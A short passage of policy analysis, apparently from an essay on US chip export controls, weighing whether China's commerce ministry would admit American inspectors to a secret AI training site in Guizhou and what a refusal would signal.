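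Admitting inspectors would also be riskier than usual. An American official who walked through a secret AI project would learn its location, size and approximate power use, which would be useful to a spy or a military planner. Beijing could not be sure that BIS would keep this information from the intelligence agencies, and BIS probably could not promise to do so.

Washington would probably want to cut off such a project whatever an inspector found. A clean report from Guizhou would show that 10,000 chips were where they should be, but it would not ease fears about the model those chips were training. As with YMTC, MOFCOM would have reason to expect a listing either way.

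If MOFCOM turned officers away from this site alone, the refusal would at least give American analysts a reason to look at it more closely. The analysts would learn less if MOFCOM also turned officers away from a few unremarkable sites.
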